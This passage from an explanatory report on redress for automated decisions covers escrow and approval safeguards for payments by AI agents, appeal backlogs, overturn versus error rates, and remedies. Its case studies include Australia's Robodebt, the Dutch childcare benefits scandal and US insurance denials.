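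| Movement of money | Who can order it | When |
|---|---|---|
| From escrow to the seller | The operator, with a receipt | If the receipt's date is within the issuing deadline |
| From escrow back to the buyer | The operator | Until the seller is paid |
| From escrow back to the buyer | The buyer, or anyone acting for her | After the escrow expires |
| Refund after the seller has the money | The operator, for the amount the seller's rules allow | Within a refund window, by default at least 30 days |

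The buyer's strongest protection is the right to reclaim expired money, which nobody can suspend and which works even if the operator disappears. Once the seller has the money, the buyer depends on a challenge window whose length varies with the proof of delivery. The suggested window is about 24 hours for flights and parcels, and about 72 hours for work done on site, where the seller's word may be the only evidence. If an airline has no such ticket, for example, the buyer can show this to the arbiter during the window, and the arbiter can order a refund. For freelance work, the seller gets nothing until the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter rules.

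A good deal still depends on trusting the operator, which decides when to pay the seller and whose own software signs the receipt. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the receipt proves only that the software reported a ticket, not that the airline issued one. The operator also limits how much each seller may owe in refunds and runs the fund of last resort. The three designers work for XDC AI, which would be the first operator. An arbiter is optional, so a buyer should find out before paying whether there is one and who chose it.

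The protocol is a design and has no measured results. The draft of 31 August 2026 contains informal arguments for its safety and a plan to test it on thousands of purchases with deliberate faults, such as an operator that crashes before paying the seller.

Escrow also has limits that testing would not remove. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trust* that it protects a buyer whose only risk is the price of the service. Someone who asks an agent to trade currencies has to hand over her capital before anyone can judge the result. For such tasks they propose an underwriter that takes on the risk for a fee and compensates the user if the agent fails, with agreed periods for claims and disputes. They have tested this only in simulation. Escrow would not solve the benefits office's problem either. If the office paid each disputed 800 into escrow, it could be sure of getting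 the money back, but the woman with the doubled wage would still be unable to pay her rent.

### People who have to keep up with agents

An agent can buy something in seconds, but its owner still has only 24 hours to notice a problem and dispute the purchase. If the agent makes 300 purchases a day and she needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take her ten hours a day. If she misses a problem, the purchase becomes final or she has to rely on the seller's refund rules.

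*AESP* (Wang, 2026) puts the human decision before the payment. The owner sets rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved sellers. The agent pays freely within them, and any other payment waits for her approval. If she does not answer within 30 minutes, the request lapses and she keeps her money, whereas in the escrow design the seller keeps the money if no one objects during the challenge window. Waiting for approval slows the agent. Wang aims for a processing delay of less than 200 milliseconds, and a 30-minute wait is 9,000 times as long.

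Approval works only if the owner reads the requests. Wang plans to count the requests as a burden, not a safeguard, because an owner who approves everything is no better protected than one whom the agent never asks. The protocol has no published results yet, and Wang leaves approval fatigue for later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that systems with many agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene.

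### When the queue outgrows the deadline

Setting a deadline for rulings does not provide the staff to meet it. British tribunals received 142,000 more cases in 2025/26 than they disposed of. If the invented office can decide 200 appeals a month and receives 300, after a year 1,200 people are waiting and a new appellant faces a six-month wait. Paying her while she waits costs 4,800 instead of 2,400, and if the office deletes logs after six months, it would delete hers just before anyone looked at her case.

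The law gives the judges who hear Medicare appeals 90 days to rule. By 2017 the average wait was more than 1,000 days. Hospitals sued, and in November 2018 a federal court ordered the health department to clear about 427,000 pending appeals in stages by the end of the 2022 financial year. By then Congress had given the appeals office a much larger budget, which made the order realistic.

The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. An American credit bureau that cannot verify a disputed entry within the legal period must delete it, so delay harms the bureau's records rather than the consumer. A Medicare appellant who had waited too long for a decision could only move her case to the next level of appeal, which had its own queue. When the vendors in the Medicare pilot missed their three-day limit, the agency wrote to them, but the patients still had to wait.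 Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, averaged 65 days against its limit of 90.

AI may lengthen these queues, because it makes an appeal almost free to write. In 2025 Australia's Fair Work Commission rejected a dismissal claim that a worker had prepared with ChatGPT and filed about two and a half years after leaving his job. The limit was 21 days. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, has named AI tools among the causes of a sharp rise in its caseload. In Britain, the Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a service that uses AI to draft objections to planning applications. Experts feared that such letters would overwhelm planning officials. These reports are evidence of pressure, but they don't measure how many of the extra cases AI caused or how many deserve to succeed.

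More appeals are not necessarily bad. Patients with plans from the public health insurance marketplaces in the United States appeal fewer than 1 per cent of refusals, so plenty of good cases probably never reach a reviewer. If an AI tool persuaded all 400 people wrongly flagged by the invented office to appeal, along with 400 of those rightly flagged, the caseworker would have 10.5 minutes for each appeal instead of 42. That might be enough if each letter named the duplicate filing or the back pay and attached the proof, but not if she had to search eight pages of fluent argument for it. The office could help by asking on its form for the disputed fact and one document that supports it. A fee or a shorter filing period would reduce the queue, but it would also deter people with good cases, including the woman who fell ill.

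## Remedies: correcting one case, similar cases and the system

Suppose, in the invented benefits case, that the woman who fell ill wins her late appeal. The tribunal orders the benefits office to restart her payments and pay her for the months it withheld. The office complies, but its system still counts duplicate wage filings twice, and the other claimants it flagged for that reason hear nothing. Whether they get help depends on whether the remedy extends beyond her case, and the tribunal may not have the power to order that.

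### Six kinds of remedy

The table runs from the narrowest remedy to the widest, with penalties last because they need not correct anything.

| Remedy | In the invented office | Who can usually order it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the decision | Restart the 800 a month | The operator on internal review, a tribunal or a court | Operator |
| Repaying and compensating | Return the missing months, and cover the bank charges they caused | A tribunal for the benefit itself, usually only a court for other losses | Operator, which may try to reclaim it from the provider |
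| Correcting the record | Delete the duplicate and the note that she was overpaid | The operator, a data protection authority or a court | Whoever holds the record |
| Reopening similar cases | Check every flag that rests on a duplicate filing | The operator, sometimes a regulator, or a court in a group action | Operator |
| Changing or withdrawing the system | Make it ignore duplicates, or switch it off | The operator or provider, a regulator or a court | Operator or provider |
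| Penalty | A fine for unlawful decisions | A regulator or a court | Operator or provider, normally to the state |

An auditor can recommend any of these but usually cannot order one.

A claimant who wins rarely recovers everything she lost. The tribunal decides what benefit she was due. If she lost her tenancy because of the missing payments, she would normally have to bring a separate claim in court and prove that the office broke a legal duty to her, not just that it made a mistake.

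Records need correcting because false information may have reached other organisations. If the office told a housing department that she had been overpaid, restarting her benefit would not correct the housing file. EU data protection law therefore requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

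Regulators can sometimes stop the use of a system. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance. It alleged that the chain's system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters. The ban protects future customers but does not compensate the people whom staff had already followed or searched.

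### How few denials appeals correct

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that people can choose in place of traditional Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers denied 4.1 million requests for treatment in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those, at least partly. The share of all denials that appeals changed was therefore

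0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093, or about 9 per cent.

That is roughly 380,000 denials. The other 3.7 million stood, nearly all because nobody appealed.

It doesn't follow that four-fifths of those 3.7 million denials were wrong. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. The figures also don't measure AI's mistakes, because they cover every denial, whether or not AI was involved. They do show that a high overturn rate can leave a lot of harm uncorrected.

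Reversal rates vary widely between companies. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0 per cent. Centene may refuse too readily or ask for the right documents too late, but its patients had to wait in either case.

Figures for 2025 come from a different dataset, which the largest insurers had to publish on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests. The fall from 80.7 per cent may reflect the change of dataset rather than a change in insurers' behaviour. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the 9 per cent calculation for 2025.

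In the 2025 data, insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the public marketplaces. Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends appeals that the insurer rejects to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review their own denials more carefully the first time. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison with Medicare Advantage is only suggestive. Automatic review does have the advantage that patients who lose their first appeal do not have to do anything to get a second review.

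### Overturn rate and error rate

The invented office knows its overturn rate (52 per cent of appeals) because it decides the appeals, but it does not know its error rate (20 per cent of all flags) because it has not checked the flags that nobody appealed. A journalist who applied the overturn rate to all 2,000 flags would report 1,040 mistakes instead of 400. A manager who counted only successful appeals would report 104, including eight flags that were correct but were reversed on appeal.

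The overturn rate can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the system makes the same 400 wrong flags next month, but the office explains the rules better, so only 40 rightly flagged people appeal instead of 80. If four of them win, the rate becomes 100 out of 160, or 62.5 per cent. The office would look worse because it had discouraged weak appeals.

A random audit avoids this problem. If the auditor checks 300 flags and finds 60 wrong, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

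1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points.

She can report that between 15.5 and 24.5 per cent of the flags are wrong, which means between 310 and 490 people. Since 96 wrongly flagged people won their appeals, appeals are correcting between about a fifth and a third of the mistakes. Calculating this share requires both sources, and the office should publish it along with its overturn rate. In the example, appeals actually correct 24 per cent of the mistakes, which leaves 304 wrongly flagged people without their money.

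Appeals can reveal rare faults that an audit might miss. Since 24 per cent of wrongly flagged people appeal and win, the chance that a fault affecting ten people produces no successful appeal is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. An audit that samples 300 of the 2,000 flags would miss all ten people about 20 per cent of the time. The estimate for appeals assumes that the ten are as likely to appeal as anyone else. If the fault affects people who cannot read the letter, there may be no appeals, and only the audit could find it.

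### From one appeal to similar cases

The office can use each successful appeal to find other people with the same problem, provided that the adjudicator records the cause and not just the result. For example, if the adjudicator writes "duplicate wage filing" instead of only "appeal allowed", the office can search its log for every flag with two identical filings from one employer in one month.

Suppose duplicates caused 150 of the 400 wrong flags. At the usual rates, 45 of those people appeal and 36 win. The search would find the other 114, including nine who appealed and lost. A few of the filings might come from people who do have two jobs at the same wage, so the office could restart the payments at once and ask each person to confirm that she has only one job.

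The back-pay claimant's case is harder because the log does not identify people like her. The office would have to write to everyone whose income jumped for a single month, tell the provider that the model lacks the field, and stop acting on such flags until the provider adds it.

The auditor can then check the repair. She draws one sample from the cases the search did not pick out, to see whether it missed any, and another from next month's flags, to see whether the fault has returned. If her random sample contains a kind of mistake that no appellant has raised, the office should also reopen the cases it affected, without waiting for a complaint.

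An operator may object that people need decisions to be final. That is a good reason not to demand money from someone years after telling her she could keep it, but a much weaker reason to keep money the operator knows it took by mistake. The time it takes to read old files is a better objection. It is also another reason to keep the log, since searching 2,000 entries takes far less time than holding 2,000 interviews.

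### Robodebt: averaging people's income

The Australian government lost appeals for years without reopening similar cases. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services ran the automated debt scheme known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

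Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then leaves work to study and claims a benefit from January. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. Australia's financial year runs from July to June, so averaging her earnings over the year gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000 between January and June. Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019. In evidence quoted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, she said that she had worked full-time for half the year and then claimed a student benefit.

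The tax figure in such a case is correct. As with the back-pay claimant, the fault is in the rule the system applies to it.

The government had warnings before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the report of a later public inquiry, records that a departmental analysis in 2014 compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent differed. A government lawyer advised the same year that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law, which bases entitlement on fortnightly income. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

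### Robodebt: making people disprove a debt

Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files for each financial year and could ask employers for details themselves. According to passages of the inquiry's report reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the scheme required the person to explain the difference online, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they did not, the department raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

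It then deducted money from her benefits or took her tax refund, and it sent some debts to private collectors, whose commission rose with the amount they recovered. A staff whistleblower warned in January 2017 that the system also counted some income twice because it misidentified employers, much like the doubled wage in the invented office. The minister's office received a summary of the warning, and the department publicly called the claims incorrect.

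### Robodebt: rulings that applied to one person

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. In March 2017, tribunal member Professor Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt, and told the department to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no error in the ruling and did not appeal. The department followed the ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's income.

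The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other claimants could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. If the department had appealed, the question would have gone to a higher tier whose decisions were public. In the Department of Social Services' transcript *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases. Shorten was attacking the previous government, but even his figure is only about one case for every thousand people against whom the department had raised such debts. The inquiry concluded that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on the scheme.

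The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, came closest to auditing it. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy criticism, and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official in the department responsible for benefits policy had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The inquiry criticised the Ombudsman's office for accepting incomplete answers when it had the power to compel better ones. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

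### Robodebt: the courts, the inquiry and the money

In September 2019, while Amato's case was pending, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser in court matters, advised that the averaging was unlawful. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and a class action began the same day. During that action the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for such debts, and it settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

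The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. In 2024 the new evidence allowed the lawyers to appeal against the first settlement and to claim misfeasance in public office, which is the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. The Royal Commission could not order compensation, but there would probably have been no second payment without it.

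| Robodebt sums | Amount in Australian dollars | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Debts raised unlawfully | At least 1.763 billion | About 433,000 people |
| Money taken from them | About 751 million | About 381,000 people |
| Refunds, as counted by the Royal Commission | 746 million | About 381,000 people |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | 112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 people |
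| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 | 475 million | Eligible people who registered |

After legal costs, the first settlement averaged about A$260 each. About 202,000 class members received nothing from it because the department had calculated their debts from payslips and other records instead of averages. The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of a relative in the scheme. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, people can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments from mid-2028. Those who choose individual assessment will therefore be paid more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

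The government expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but the inquiry estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement. Taxpayers bore the whole loss. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

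The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would connect single cases to the system. It recommended that officials identify tribunal rulings with wider implications and bring them to the attention of senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended that government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and that debt collection normally stop while someone disputes the debt. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

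### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, appeals failed for a different reason. Until 2019 the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it wrongly treated as fraudsters. A parent who could not document a small part of her own contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit. For several years a risk model helped choose which applications staff would check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff did not learn why the model had given an application a high score.

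Dutch parents could appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, and still lose, because until October 2019 it accepted the all-or-nothing rule that was ruining them. Australians who won at the tribunal at least had their own debts corrected. A better way of applying successful appeals to similar cases would not have helped the Dutch parents, because too few appeals succeeded. Journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyers exposed the problem, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

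The state then offered each recognised victim a flat €30,000, so that people would not have to prove every loss before receiving anything. Those with larger losses had to apply for more, and many waited years. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Because the fine only moved money from one public account to another, any deterrent effect must have come from the publicity.

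### When a law gives no right to sue

The Australian claimants could go to court because ordinary law let them reclaim money the government had no right to take. Newer AI laws often leave enforcement to officials. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and National Law Review criticises a similar gap in SB 947, California's law on automated discipline and dismissal.

A faulty door reader recorded the warehouse worker as an hour late every day. If his employer dismisses him without the required human check, he can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties of $500 per violation. Under this law he cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress. He might have a claim under a different law if the dismissal were discriminatory, but a faulty door reader affects all workers alike. An employer could reasonably decide that paying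 an occasional $500 is cheaper than reviewing cases carefully. The National Law Review article argues the workers' side, but its account of the remedies is enough to show this problem.

The case against private lawsuits is that they can cost defendants far more than the harm done. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving loss. When the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature later limited each person to one award. A company facing a claim of that size may settle even if it has a good defence, and a small firm may give up a useful tool to avoid the risk.

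Lawyers and funders also take a share. In the second Robodebt settlement, A$35 million of the A$475 million goes to the company that financed the case. The government pays another A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. If administration uses the full A$60 million, about a fifth of the government's total payment will go to people other than the victims. That is a large share, but the judge in the first case doubted in 2021 that anyone would have brought it if the law firm had not agreed to work for no fee unless it won.

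Most of the Illinois problem came from fixed sums that multiplied with every scan. A law could instead let people sue for their actual losses, after giving the operator a short time to put things right. The warehouse worker would then have a claim for his wages, and an employer that promptly reinstated him with back pay would owe him little more. This would not much help the woman with the doubled wage if she had to sue alone over a few months' benefit. She would need a free tribunal or a group claim. EU law already allows approved consumer organisations to bring group claims in many fields.

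A public agency can also sue on behalf of a group, if it has the staff and chooses to. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay a total of $365,000 to the more than 200 people it had rejected and to invite them to apply again. The other applicants did not have to know that software had rejected them or hire a lawyer.
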